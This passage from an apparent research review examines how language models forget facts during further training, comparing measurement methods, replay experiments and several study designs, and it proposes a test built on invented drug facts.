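Tracking the right answer's logit can detect changes long before the model's answer changes, but a lower logit doesn't always mean that the answer has become less likely. Suppose the right answer's logit falls from 10 to 6 while that of its only close competitor falls from 8 to 2. The measure records 4 points of forgetting, although the right answer's lead has grown from 2 points to 4. Comparing the right answer's logit with those of plausible wrong answers would avoid this problem. The log-probabilities that the team reports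 in an appendix also take the other answers into account.

Yao and colleagues also found that models forgot more about the concepts they had learned most strongly. Part of that pattern may come from the formulas for learning and forgetting, since both include s₁. If s₁ happens to be unusually high for a concept, its learning and forgetting will both look larger.

Using real relations also has a drawback, because a model could appear to have retained facts that it had forgotten. If it has retained that the creature barks and lives in a kennel, it may identify the creature as a dog and predict the rest.

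In a further experiment, GPT-2 Large learned recent real-world facts before training on the biographies. After the biography training, it answered 1.9% of questions about those facts correctly without replay, and 11.8% with replay of a random 1% of the old concepts. If the replayed concepts had a typical number of questions each, they could account for only about one percentage point of the increase, so most of it must have come from facts the model didn't see again. This agrees with the result from replaying half of the invented people.

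Yao and colleagues traced which parts of the network produced the answers about each concept, and replayed the concepts for which those parts were most densely connected. Choosing the 1% this way raised accuracy to 22.5%.

### How the designs compare

No design is best on every point. In the table, "exposure" means how precisely the researchers know which text the model was trained on, and "reasoning" means using a fact to work out something else.

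| Design | Exposure | Realism | Rewording | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Not known for each fact | Real papers | None | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fact is in the corpus, but earlier exposure is unknown | Real abstracts | Paraphrases and another language | None |
| Chang and colleagues | Exact step and wording | Invented passages within ordinary pretraining text | Paraphrases | Combining sentences from one passage |
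| Wang and colleagues, biographies | Exact | Sentences built from templates | New biographies of the same people | None |
| Yao and colleagues, invented names | Exact for the new names | Real relations in template sentences | Unseen templates | None |

The last column is the weakest. Only Chang and colleagues tested whether a model could combine facts, and they measured the probability of a phrase instead of asking the model to solve a problem. Yao and colleagues say that their test leaves out this kind of use. If a model remembers what dravitol blocks, none of these tests would show whether it could use that fact to advise a patient taking morvane.

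Researchers could fill this gap by inserting passages about invented drugs into a real biomedical corpus, much as Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into ordinary pretraining text. They could vary how often each fact appears and in how many wordings, train a model on the corpus, and then train it on physics papers that never mention the drugs. Plain questions, reworded questions and problems that require two facts would test different kinds of retention. Questions about invented drugs left out of the corpus would measure how often the model guesses correctly.

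Real facts would still be needed as a check, because they are connected to other things the model has learned. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes counting how often each real fact appears in a model's training text and measuring recall against that count. The researchers warn that the count is only approximate, because other passages may contain enough information for the model to guess a fact. But if recall of real and invented facts with similar counts fell at similar rates during physics training, there would be much less reason to worry that the invented ones were misleading.
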